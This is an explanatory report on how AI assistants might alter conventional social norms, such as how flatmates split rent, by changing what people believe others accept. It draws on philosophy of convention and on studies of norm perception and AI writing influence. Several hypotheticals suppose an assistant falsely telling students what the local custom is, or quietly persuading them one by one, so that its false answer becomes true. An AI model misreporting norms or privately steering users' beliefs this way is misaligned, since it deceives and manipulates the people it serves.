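# How AI systems can change a social norm by changing the beliefs it rests on

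## Norms that exist because people accept them

A social norm is an informal rule about what people may, should or must not do in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives examples ranging from rules against theft and promise-breaking to rules about how close to stand to somebody during a conversation. Such rules can work without being written down. Some norms would arguably bind people whatever anyone thought of them. Others, which this report calls *conventional norms*, hold in a group at least partly because its members accept them and expect the other members to. Examples include norms about which greeting is polite and how friends divide a restaurant bill.

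People now ask AI assistants about these norms, and developers try to build systems that respect them. An assistant that answers the same question for much of a group can change what the group accepts and expects. If the norm is conventional, that change can alter the norm itself, and therefore the correct answer to the question.

### The size of a room and the fairness of a rent

Suppose three students share a flat in a university town. The rent is 1,200 a month, and the bedrooms measure 10, 14 and 16 square metres. The students could each pay 400, or they could split the rent by room size and pay 300, 420 and 480. Most flatmates in the town split by room size, and some split equally. Many of them ask the same AI assistant what is fair before they decide.

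Which split counts as fair among flatmates in this town depends on what they think and expect of one another, unlike the size of the smallest room, which anyone can check with a tape measure even if the whole town is wrong about it. Splitting by room size is the local norm because flatmates accept it, expect one another to use it and think badly of someone who won't. *Acceptance* here means all these attitudes and expectations together. The *acceptance share*, written *a*, is the fraction of a group that accepts a given norm. If 70 of every 100 flatmates accept the room-size split, *a* = 0.7.

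The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), uses a story about the last person alive on earth to show how norms differ from physical objects. The survivor finds a broken chair, which will stay in its corner whether or not anyone thinks of it again. But the norms of the survivor's old life, such as telling the truth or wearing the colours of a motorcycle club, disappeared with the other people, because nobody is left to hold the beliefs that sustained them.

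A norm consists of people's acceptance of it, so it depends on opinion more closely than the size of a room does. A landlord who thinks a room is too small may hire a builder to move a wall, but the opinion only causes the change. Once the wall has been moved, the room's size doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Philosophers use the term *constitutive dependence* when some facts make up another fact and do not merely cause it, as acceptance makes up a norm.

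People can be wrong about a norm even when it exists only by convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) points out that someone may own a house because of social convention, and it is still true that they own it. Likewise, a newcomer who thinks that equal splitting is the norm in the town is mistaken. The rent example also doesn't show that all of ethics rests on convention. Bicchieri separates social norms from moral ones by asking whether "everybody does it" will pass as a justification. It may pass for someone who hasn't paid their dues to a club that nobody pays, but not for a soldier who joined in an atrocity. Someone may also reasonably hold that one way of splitting rent is truly fair whatever students think, but that is a different question from what counts as fair in this town.

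### Conventions as solutions to coordination problems

The standard philosophical account of convention comes from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). Lewis starts from the *coordination problem*, a situation in which people can fit their actions together to everyone's benefit in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two people who want to have dinner together at one of two restaurants, Luigi's or Fabio's. Neither minds which restaurant it is, and each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. They will meet if each expects the other to go to the same restaurant.

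A convention, for Lewis, is a regularity in how a population behaves when such a problem keeps coming back. In paraphrase, the regularity has to meet five conditions:

1. Everyone follows it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow it.
3. People have roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers general conformity to it, as long as all the others, or all but one, conform.
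5. There is a rival regularity, incompatible with it, that everyone would prefer in just the same way if practically all the others followed that one.

All of this must also be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right is the usual example. Drivers keep right because others do, and they would keep left if others kept left. The second condition explains why a convention lasts, because nobody has a reason to depart from it while they expect others to follow it. The fifth makes the convention arbitrary. Together, these conditions leave a convention open to influence, since a population that came to expect the alternative would have just as good a reason to follow it.

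Critics have attacked nearly every part of the definition. Margaret Gilbert, also a philosopher, objects that it demands too much conformity, since sending a thank-you note after a dinner party could still be the convention in a circle where few people bother any more. Lewis eventually settled on a version that allows some exceptions. Gilbert also objects that the definition has no "ought" in it, although people who break conventions are usually told they should have kept to them. Lewis had already argued that once a convention is in place, people can see that others expect them to conform and want them to, so a breach will tend to bring reproach or distrust. Gilbert answers that this shows only that such reactions tend to follow a breach.

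The rent example partly fits Lewis's account. The flatmates need to settle on some split, and a quarrel every month is worse for all of them than either rule. But the third condition fails because, unlike the diners choosing between restaurants, the flatmates are not indifferent between the rules. Under equal shares, the student in the largest room pays 80 less a month and the student in the smallest room pays 100 more. A rule that costs someone money each month needs more to sustain it than the expectation that others will follow it.

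### What people expect of one another

Bicchieri supplies the missing part by distinguishing two kinds of expectation.

An *empirical expectation* is a belief about what others in the group do, such as a newly arrived student's belief that most flats in the town split the rent by room size.

A *normative expectation* is a belief about what others in the group think one ought to do, and often also that they may punish anyone who doesn't do it. The same student has one if they believe local flatmates would think it shabby to take the biggest room while paying only an equal share.

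On Bicchieri's account, a convention in the narrow sense needs only empirical expectations. Someone who wants to be understood has reason to use the sign language that others use, even if no one disapproves of the alternative. A *social norm* needs both empirical and normative expectations, because it typically requires something that is not in people's immediate interest. They prefer to follow it only if they think others follow it and think others believe they should. The rent split is closer to a social norm than to a pure convention because some people gain from it and others lose. Social norms and conventions are both conventional norms in the broad sense, since they rest on acceptance.

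Both kinds of expectation differ from a person's own opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of John, who has to divide some money. If he believes he ought to divide it equally, that is a personal belief. If he believes others think he ought to divide it fairly, and may punish him if he does not, that is a normative expectation. When the two conflict, Bicchieri predicts that people will act on the normative expectation. This is consistent with the social psychology research the entry reviews, which finds that beliefs people think their group shares correlate with behaviour, while purely personal ones often do not. The entry also distinguishes norms from habits by whether the behaviour depends on what people expect others to do. People brush their teeth whether or not they expect others to, but hardly anyone would ask for a salary in proportion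 to their education if they expected their colleagues to go by seniority.

Because people act on what they think others think, a whole group can be mistaken about what its members believe. In *pluralistic ignorance*, most people privately reject a norm but wrongly think that most others support it. Dawes reported a milder error of this type in the 1970s, from interviews with landlords. Every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Bicchieri explains how such errors can sustain a norm that most people dislike. People see others comply but cannot see that they dislike complying, and fear of ridicule keeps them from saying what they think. Each person attributes their own conformity to social pressure and everyone else's to conviction, and concludes that they are alone in disliking the norm.

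The same thing could happen with the rent. Suppose most students in the town had privately come to think it petty to measure bedrooms, but each assumed the others would insist on it. They would go on splitting the rent by room size. An assistant asked what people in the town consider fair could then give either the rule students follow and believe others support, or the rule they would privately choose.

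### Three ways to aim an AI system at a norm

An AI system can *report* a norm. For example, when a student asks how people in the area split the rent, the assistant describes what appears to be the custom.

An AI system can also *predict* how people would judge a particular act. For instance, it could estimate how fair local students would find it if the occupant of the largest room paid 480. The system can use such estimates to choose its own conduct even if no user sees them.

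A developer can instead *reward* the system for satisfying the norm. A *norm target* is an objective that rewards a system for acting as a norm requires, or as people accept. For example, the rent assistant might earn a higher score whenever all the flatmates call its proposed split fair. Training then reinforces whatever raises the score, and the score depends on both what the assistant proposes and what the flatmates accept.

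Of the three, prediction is the easiest to measure. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 everyday behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 randomly chosen scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked language models to estimate the average American rating of every scenario, repeating each question five times and averaging the answers. They scored both models and people by the mean distance of their ratings from the human average.

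| Model | Mean error, in points on the 0–9 scale | Share of the 555 people who were further off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average ratings between scenarios (R² = 0.89). The researchers also rounded the models' answers to whole numbers, because the people could not answer in decimals. GPT-4.5 still came closer to the average than 553 of the 555 people, and the other models beat between 96.0 and 98.7 per cent of them.

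The percentages are not fully comparable, because the models predicted an average while the people gave their own ratings. A participant who knew the average but disagreed with it would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness mostly reflects a shared standard and only slightly reflects personal taste. They also say that future work could give people the same prediction task. Until someone does, the study is strong evidence that models can estimate average American opinion about everyday conduct, but much weaker evidence that they know the norms better than Americans do. The study also cannot separate a participant's own view from what that participant thinks the general view is, and these differ under pluralistic ignorance.

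The models' mistakes also followed a pattern. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while people rated it 6.43, probably because they were thinking of hymns and prayers. Across the 555 scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.29 and 0.60. So a student who doubts one assistant's account of a norm and asks a second assistant gets a less independent opinion than it seems.

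Language models can misjudge even national norms, which are easier to estimate than local customs. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with ratings of 150 scenarios by 25,422 people in 90 societies. All four models estimated the differences between societies at less than half the size that the survey measured. They were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting, with a correlation between estimates and survey ratings of only 0.23 to 0.33 for the average scenario. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. The survey's figures for each country are rough because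 it relied on convenience samples made up largely of students, although students and full samples gave almost identical averages. An assistant asked about a rent custom in one university town might well answer with a custom from somewhere else.

Suppose the assistant gets both questions about the flat wrong, telling students all over the town that the smallest room measures 12 square metres and that people in the town split the rent equally. The room stays at 10 square metres however many students believe the first claim. The claim about the rent is also false at first, with *a* at 0.7 for the room-size split. But students who believe it will expect equal shares, propose them, and suppose that others would object to anything else, so *a* begins to fall. If it falls far enough, equal splitting becomes the norm in the town and the assistant's answer becomes correct, in part because the assistant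 gave it. Anyone who then checked the answer against local custom would find no error.

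## Which beliefs have to change for the norm to change

When an assistant tells students across the town that people there split the rent equally, it may change what they think is fair, what they expect other flatmates to do, and how they think others would judge them. Philosophers disagree about which of these changes would end the room-size norm. Two well-known definitions of a norm lead to different answers in ordinary cases, so anyone asking whether an AI system has changed a norm must first decide what counts as changing it.

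### Causes and constituents

In *Social Ontology*, Mason and Ritchie distinguish causal from constitutive dependence. Something depends *causally* on social factors if they help to bring it into existence. It depends *constitutively* on them if it can't be defined without mentioning them, if it couldn't exist without them, or if it exists in virtue of them. A compound that chemists synthesise depends on social practices only causally. Nobody would have made it without those practices, but a chemist can define it without mentioning them, and it would still exist if the practices ended.

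In the rent example, the norm consists of the students' attitudes and expectations. An assistant's answer is not part of the norm, but it can change those attitudes and expectations, and once enough of them have changed, the norm has already changed.

In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle explains how something can be a fact because people accept it. A twenty-euro note works as money only because people collectively accept it as money, whereas shoes and pocket knives work because of their physical structure. Searle calls a function that depends on collective acceptance a *status function*, and gives its general form as "X counts as Y in context C". Among flatmates in this town, for example, paying 480 for the largest room counts as paying a fair share.

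Searle also distinguishes assertions, which aim to match an existing reality, from declarations, which make something so by representing it as so. A chair who says "the meeting is adjourned" thereby adjourns it. The assistant's statement that people in the town split the rent equally is an assertion, and it is false when the assistant first makes it. If enough students believe it, it has much the same effect as a declaration, although nobody gave the assistant the authority to make one.

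A related debate began with colour. In 1989 the philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term *response-dependent* for concepts, such as red, that have a built-in connection to how people respond to things. Yates (2008) explains in *Response-Dependence* that a thing is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers in normal conditions. One could say the same of being square. Crispin Wright argues that the two statements differ because observers' judgements of shape reflect a fact that is already settled, while their judgements of colour help to settle which things are red. His test is to describe the normal conditions in detail, without simply calling them "whatever conditions make people judge correctly", and then to ask whether one could know the statement to be true without investigating the world. One plausibly could for red, but not for square.

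Philip Pettit's version is weaker. On the theory that Johnston explored, redness is simply a thing's disposition to look red. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, allows that red may be an ordinary physical property of surfaces, and uses people's responses only to explain why the word "red" came to refer to that property. Likewise, when a model learns the word "fair" from people's ratings, the ratings explain how it came to apply the word as it does, but it doesn't follow that fairness consists of ratings.

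Norms also differ from colours. A ruby that nobody has dug up is still red because people *would* see it as red, but Hindriks (2006) argues in *Acceptance-dependence* that social facts depend on how groups *actually* respond. Shells are not money in a society that has never accepted them, even if its members would accept them if somebody suggested it. Shells therefore stop being money once enough people are persuaded to stop accepting them. Hindriks adds that a group can delegate its acceptance to an authority, as players let a referee settle the score. If students came to treat the assistant as the referee of rent disputes, its verdicts could settle what counts as fair among them for as long as they accepted it in that role.

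### Two definitions of a norm

These accounts establish that a norm consists at least partly of attitudes, but not which ones. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Bicchieri builds the definition on *conditional preferences*, which are preferences that a person has only on the condition that certain expectations are in place. Take a behavioural rule R for situations of type S, in which people's interests conflict but everyone can gain by agreeing. R is a social norm in a population P if a sufficiently large subset of P meets two conditions:

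- *Contingency:* each member of the subset knows that R exists and applies to S.
- *Conditional preference:* each prefers to conform to R in S, provided that (a) they believe "a sufficiently large subset of P conforms to R" in S, and either (b) they believe that a sufficiently large subset expects them to conform, or (b′) they believe that these people expect it, prefer it, and may sanction their behaviour.

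People who meet both conditions are *conditional followers*. The population *follows* R only if enough conditional followers actually hold the beliefs in (a) and in (b) or (b′), and prefer to conform as a result. So a norm can exist while nobody follows it. Bicchieri is less strict about this distinction elsewhere in the chapter, where a norm's existence also depends on enough people expecting others to follow it.

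The rival definition comes from *Explaining Norms* (2013), by Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood. A normative principle P is a norm within a group G if and only if:

1. "A significant proportion of the members of G have P-corresponding normative attitudes"; and
2. a significant proportion of the members of G *know* that condition 1 holds.

Henderson (2014), in a review of *Explaining Norms*, lists the attitudes that qualify as normative, including judgements about what people ought to do, normative expectations of them, and reactive attitudes such as resentment. A student who thinks flatmates ought to pay by room size, and would blame one who didn't, has a normative attitude. Merely wanting them to pay that way is not enough. The definition does not require people to behave as the norm demands.

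Brennan and colleagues defend their definition with examples of invented peoples. The Philanthropians all believe that people must give half their income to feed the poor, and they disapprove of anyone who gives less, but they prefer to buy luxuries whatever other people do. Brennan and colleagues hold that the Philanthropians have a norm of giving even though they lack the conditional preference. Henderson doubts that people could sincerely disapprove of those who give less while caring so little about giving themselves.

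The Chastians are a harder case for Bicchieri. They live by chaste principles, but many secretly have a conditional preference for a much less chaste code. If conditional preferences were enough to make a norm, that secret code would be their norm, which seems wrong. The same difficulty arises with the rent. Plenty of students who pay by room size would presumably pay equal shares if everyone else did and expected it of them, so equal splitting may already exist in the town as a norm that nobody follows. Bicchieri's contingency condition might rule out such cases, and the summary of her view that Brennan and colleagues criticise omits it. But Bicchieri also describes conditional followers simply as people who know about the rule and have the preference, and the difficulty remains on that reading.

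Gaus (2014), in another review of *Explaining Norms*, objects to using counterexamples to test definitions of a norm. Counterexamples test how English speakers use the word "norm", whereas a definition meant to explain behaviour should be judged by its predictions, and experiments have confirmed some of Bicchieri's surprising predictions. That is a good reason to use Bicchieri's definition to forecast how students will split the rent, but a weaker reason to use it to decide whether a norm still has the support of the people who live under it.

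### Four changes in the rent town

Suppose most students in the town think people should split by room size, know that others think so too, and do it. An assistant could disturb this in four ways.

| What the assistant changes | Bicchieri's definition | Brennan and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|
| One student's beliefs about the custom | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Everyone's beliefs about what others think | Norm exists, but people don't follow it | Norm gone |
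| Most students' own attitudes, without anyone noticing | Unchanged, if conditional preferences survive | Norm gone |
| Both attitudes and expectations | People don't follow it; gone only if conditional preferences go too | Norm gone |

If the assistant tells one newcomer that equal splitting is the custom, the newcomer no longer follows the room-size norm on Bicchieri's definition, and on the other definition no longer knows what most students think. Neither change affects the norm in a town with thousands of students. Either could affect the norm of a single flat of three, because Bicchieri expects practically every member of a small group to be a conditional follower of its norms.

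The assistant changes only what the students believe about each other's views. It falsely tells every student that the others now think measuring rooms is petty, but each student still thinks that splitting the rent by room size is right. The norm still exists on Bicchieri's definition, because the students would prefer to pay by size if they thought others did so and expected it of them. They stop following it because they no longer believe that others expect it. The norm no longer exists on Brennan and colleagues' definition, because the students must know that others share their attitudes, and they cannot know this while they believe the opposite.

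The students' own attitudes may not last long either. Brennan and colleagues hold that the attitudes behind a social norm, unlike those behind a moral one, rest partly on the presumption that people follow a certain practice. If a student thinks splitting by size is right partly because people in the town do it, the student has less reason to think so after hearing that they have stopped.

Suppose the assistant persuades nine in ten students, in separate conversations, that measuring bedrooms is petty, and none of them tells anyone. The result is pluralistic ignorance, in which most students' own attitudes have changed but they think the others' haven't. If they would still rather pay by size than defy what their flatmates seem to expect, then on one definition the norm exists and they follow it. On the other definition the norm is gone, even if students keep paying by size, because most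 no longer have the attitudes it consists of. The knowledge condition also fails, because students can't know that most others have those attitudes when most don't.

*Both attitudes and expectations.* The assistant persuades most students that measuring is petty and that everyone else agrees. They stop splitting by size, and on Brennan and colleagues' definition the norm is gone. On Bicchieri's definition, the norm still exists, although nobody follows it, if the students would go back to splitting by size once they thought others were doing so and expected it again. Otherwise it is gone. On Bicchieri's looser wording, it is gone either way.

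The definitions differ most when people are persuaded privately and nobody notices. Researchers who measured only rent payments would find no change, even if a survey of students' own opinions would show that support for the norm had collapsed.

### How far beliefs about a norm can stray from the norm

A model that answers questions about the town needs separate concepts of how things are and what people believe about them. The size of a room can differ by any amount from what people believe it to be. A developer could therefore test whether the model separates the two concepts by asking about cases in which everyone is wrong.

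Any one person can be wrong about a conventional norm, so the norm is distinct from people's beliefs about it. But there is a limit to how far the two can differ. Hindriks points out that someone may wrongly believe that shells are money by wrongly assuming that others accept them. A whole community cannot make that mistake as long as its members are right about one another's attitudes.

How wrong people can be about their own norms depends on how a norm is defined. Brennan and colleagues' definition rules out a norm that nobody knows about, but it allows a whole town to believe in a norm that has gone, as the town does after the unnoticed persuasion. On Bicchieri's definition, a whole town can wrongly believe that a norm has died out, because whether the norm exists depends on what people would prefer if the old expectations came back. But the conditional followers cannot all wrongly believe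 that people have stopped following the norm, because any of them who believes this will stop too.

Mistaken beliefs about rent splitting can last a long time, because a student sees the arrangements in only a few flats. Bicchieri conjectures that this is why norms about private behaviour outlive other norms, and that they may decay very quickly once people learn how many others deviate.

A group can also establish a rule by accepting it and still be wrong about what the rule requires. Hindriks treats this as indirect dependence, in which people accept the rule and the rule then determines the particular cases. Under the room-size rule, the student in the smallest room owes 300, because the room makes up 10 of the flat's 40 square metres. If all three flatmates believed it measured 12, they would agree on about 343 and all be wrong. When a student asks an assistant for a fair share, the flatmates'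 opinions can settle which rule applies but not how big the room is.

### Whether agreement can make a split fair

Many philosophers would object that agreement cannot change what is fair. Simon Blackburn, whom Yates quotes, argues that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, this would show only that everyone had deteriorated, not that it was permissible. One reply ties the standard to the responses people have now, so that later changes in opinion don't count. In *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, Miller makes a similar objection to Searle's account, in which rights and duties can exist only through collective acceptance. If all the students in the town, including the foreign ones, agreed that foreigners should pay double for the same room, the objector would say that the arrangement was unfair and that the students had failed to see it.

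Conventionalists reply that people call a division fair because their society has settled on it. Bicchieri holds that fairness norms have no inherent goodness beyond their role in regulating how a society distributes goods. Anthropologists have described traditional societies that allocate goods by rank, where everyone involved accepts the result as just.

The economists Ken Binmore and Peyton Young and the philosopher Brian Skyrms have developed this kind of reply with models of bargaining. In a simple version, two people each demand a percentage of some sum. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each person gets what they demanded, and otherwise both get nothing. Someone who expects the other to demand 60 does best to demand 40, because 45 would bring nothing and 35 would waste 5. The same reasoning supports 50 and 50, or any other pair that adds up to 100. Many divisions are therefore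 consistent with self-interest, and the players need shared expectations to settle on one. In Skyrms's simulations, populations usually evolve towards equal division, though some get stuck with one side demanding a third and the other two thirds. That result doesn't settle the rent dispute, because the rooms differ, and the students could split the rent equally per person or per square metre.

The models explain well why different societies regard different divisions as fair. They do not show that a society's settling on a division makes it fair, which is the claim the objector denies. Gaus describes a position between these two views. Some moral norms, such as the norm against slavery, bind a person whatever others think, while others bind only if enough people share them. Many philosophers think property norms are of the second kind, and the choice between dividing equally and dividing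 by room size plausibly is too. Either rule is tolerable, so local acceptance can settle which one flatmates owe it to each other to follow. If a town accepted a rule that charged foreigners double, its acceptance would establish that the norm existed there but would not make the rule fair.

Whether a norm is social or personal depends partly on people's psychology. Bicchieri regards norms of justice as social norms, but Gaus reports a suggestion by the philosopher Shaun Nichols that even equal division may be a *personal norm*, one that people would follow even if they believed nobody else favoured it. An assistant would have to change a person's own mind to dislodge a personal norm, because misreporting what others think would not work.

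### What "partly" leaves open

A conventional norm holds at least partly because people accept it, but neither definition specifies how many people make up a "sufficiently large subset" or a "significant proportion". Bicchieri treats how much deviance a norm can withstand as an empirical question, and the answer may vary from norm to norm. If an assistant lowers the share of people who accept a norm from 0.7 to 0.4, the norm may or may not have ended under either definition.

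The word also leaves open whether a norm needs something besides attitudes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2026), in *What are social norms?*, argue that attitudes are typically effects of a norm, not parts of it. On their account, a norm arises when enough members of a group have communicated to enough others that they want some behaviour to be obligatory. This communication can be nonverbal. For example, Londoners maintain the rule of standing on the right on escalators partly by tutting at people who block the left.

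To show that attitudes are not enough for a norm, Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a group whose members all dream, independently, that the others expect a certain behaviour. They wake up believing this, begin to expect the behaviour themselves, and act accordingly. Dietrich and Spiekermann say the group has only the illusion of a norm until its members communicate their support for it. An assistant would produce nearly the same situation if it told each student, in a separate conversation, that people in the town expect equal shares. The equal-split norm would begin only when the students started holding one another to it.

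On this account, an assistant could also weaken the room-size norm without misleading anyone. Dietrich and Spiekermann hold that a norm lapses if its supporters fall silent for too long, or if newcomers replace the members who took part in the communication. In a university town, newcomers replace most of the students every few years. If they learned the custom from an assistant instead of from other students, the norm could lapse even if they all paid by room size and approved of it, because students would no longer be telling one another that they ought to pay that way.

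## How reports, advice and AI-written text move those beliefs

An assistant can weaken the room-size norm only if its answers change what students believe. It might tell them what other flatmates in the town accept, advise them on which split is right without mentioning anyone else's opinion, or supply wording that they adopt without noticing. The best field evidence is on statements about what others accept, and it comes from studies that did not involve AI.

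### Telling people what others accept

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, report an experiment from October 2017 with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. Few Saudi women worked outside the home at the time, and husbands commonly made the final decision on whether their wives did. The men came to a hotel in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city, and each knew 15 of the others on average.

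In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then offered a prize for the best guess of how many others in the room had agreed. The average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men guessed too low. Most of the men therefore had a false normative expectation about neighbours they knew, which is an example of pluralistic ignorance.

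The researchers showed a randomly chosen half of the men a chart of the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, interviewers called the men and asked what had happened since.

| Outcome | Men shown nothing | Men shown the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service that day | 23.5% | 32.0% |
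| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had since been to an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife now worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% (could be chance) |
| Average guess of support among neighbours | 43.9% | 56.6% |

The change in beliefs lasted for months after a single chart. It also extended beyond the people in the room, since the follow-up question was about the neighbourhood in general. The job results are harder to interpret because they come from the husbands' reports and about a quarter of the original sample dropped out of the follow-up analysis. Some wives may also have applied for jobs because of the matching service rather than because their husbands still thought differently about the neighbours.

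The researchers didn't ask the men for their own opinions again after showing them the chart, so they cannot rule out that it changed some men's minds. But the effect on sign-ups was just as large among men who had approved of women working from the start and so didn't need persuading. Among the 65 who had disapproved, sign-ups also appeared to rise, from about 11 per cent to about 22 per cent, though in so small a group the rise could be due to chance. Even if it was real, some of these men may have still disapproved but stopped worrying about what their neighbours would think.

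A second experiment was closer to what an assistant does. A Saudi survey company was recruiting around 300 women to conduct interviews for a day. They could work by telephone from home, or in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. The company told a random part of the group, in a short written statement, that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey thought women should be allowed to work outside the home. Among the women who were not told this, 18 per cent chose the mall and 15 per cent turned up there. The statement raised the first share by 15 percentage points and the second by 11. It changed what these women did although the employer was not part of their own circle.

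Another survey by the same researchers suggests that such statements will have most effect on men who rarely discuss the subject with friends and relatives. These men had very large misperceptions, while men who discussed it often had only small ones. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. It largely reproduced the underestimate, but the pattern was markedly different for questions about how women's work affects the family. Correcting beliefs may therefore work on one question but not on a closely related one, where there may be no error to correct.

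The message was true in both experiments. An assistant that gave students a false figure for the room-size split could plausibly shift their expectations in the same way, because a newcomer has no better way to check the figure than these men had. The false figure would probably have less effect on students who often talk about rent.

### What people read into a ruling

People also infer what others think from the decisions of institutions. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the ruling. After it, people thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own views did not change.

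In Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, members of the research team describe the rise in perceived support as twice the size of the rise in personal support over the previous 15 years. That compares a change in people's guesses about others with a change in their own opinions, so it gives a sense of scale, not a number of percentage points. According to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017), the shift in perceived norms was still there weeks after the ruling. The team's tracking ended at four weeks, so it is unknown whether the shift lasted for months, as the Saudi one did.

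Before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck had also run an experiment in which they told some of 1,673 people that experts thought a decision in favour of same-sex marriage was very likely, and told others that it was very unlikely. Those told it was very likely estimated public support to be higher, and this time their own attitudes were more favourable too. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiment compared people who had just read opposite predictions, whereas the survey followed the same people through a real ruling they had probably expected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, Tankard explains that personal opinions are harder to shift because they are tied to a person's other views, such as religious ones.

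Attitudes may still follow over a longer period. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes research which found that, as states legalised same-sex marriage one by one, anti-gay bias fell more sharply in those that passed the legislation themselves. But those states chose their own laws, and opinion there may already have been changing faster.

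A ruling can also move beliefs about public opinion away from the position the ruling takes. In 2022 the US Supreme Court removed the constitutional right to abortion, against majority opinion. Clark, Paluck and colleagues, in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, drew on 5,489 interviews with a panel of respondents and 10,107 interviews in separate samples. After the ruling, people's estimates of the share of Americans who supported legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points in the panel and 2.0 in the separate samples. Personal support for legal abortion did not change significantly in the panel but rose by 2.6 points in the separate samples. Clark and colleagues argue that people inferred public opinion from the extensive coverage of opposition to the decision rather than from the decision itself.

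If the university announced that all flats should split the rent equally, students would see who objected and could adjust their idea of the norm. When an assistant gives the same advice to each student privately, a student who thinks it is absurd may close the window and never learn that most other students reacted the same way.

### Advice and help with writing

Americans drew conclusions about public opinion from a Supreme Court ruling that was only about what the Constitution required. Advice from an AI assistant could work similarly. If the assistant says that equal shares are fair, a student may take that as a judgement about rent, as a sign of what most people think, or as both. The second reading seems likely for a system that learned from many people's writing, but this is a conjecture from the court studies, which did not test it.

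Experiments on AI writing assistance show more directly that a language model can change people's own attitudes. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) reviews several. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), people wrote about a debate with the help of a model that favoured one side. This changed both the arguments they wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards. Unlike the marriage ruling, this help changed attitudes, possibly because participants had just put the model's side of the case into their own text.

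Among the other experiments in the review, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) found that AI-suggested replies changed the emotional tone of conversations and how the partners perceived each other. These perceptions are beliefs about an individual, not a group. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles, but this does not show whether the participants came to prefer those styles or to think that others expected them. Most experiments of this kind last a single session, so they provide little evidence of how long the effects persist.

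People seem to rely on such help most when they are hurried or unsure. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an analysis by Liang and colleagues (2024) of peer reviews for AI conferences. The estimated share of AI-modified text was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and in those whose reviewers reported less confidence. Students who have to settle the rent in the week they move in are also short of time, and many have never done it before.

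When somebody repeats advice, it can also become a statement about what others accept. Suppose a student asks the assistant for help with a message to future flatmates, and the assistant drafts an argument for equal shares. The flatmates will read it as the student's own conviction. Liapis and Panagopoulos call this *provenance laundering*, where wording from a model circulates with the credibility of the person who repeats it. The message also gives the flatmates evidence of what local students think one ought to do, so the assistant has affected their normative expectations without talking to them.

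### Words that people pick up

People can pick up wording from language models even when nobody is trying to persuade them. These models overuse certain English words, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". It is hard to tell whether such a word in a written text came from a person or a chatbot, so researchers have studied speech instead.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, mostly on science and technology. They took equal numbers of episodes of each podcast from before and after 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and compared how often 20 words that earlier work had associated with AI appeared. As a group, these words became significantly more frequent. "Surpass", for example, rose from 1.5 to 3.5 uses per million words. A comparison group of 87 synonyms did not change significantly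 in frequency overall.

Taken individually, 14 of the 20 words became more common, but only five rose significantly, and "delve" was not one of those five. Six became less common, including "realm" and "crucial", which both fell significantly. "Align" became more common, but perhaps only because people on technology podcasts now talk about aligning AI with human values.

The study is weak evidence that AI caused the increase. Anderson and colleagues say they have no estimate of how people would have spoken without ChatGPT. Many of the words were already becoming more common in writing, so models may have learned an existing trend and amplified it. The researchers had no record of which speakers used AI or read AI-written text. Also, people who appear on popular technology podcasts are not typical English speakers.

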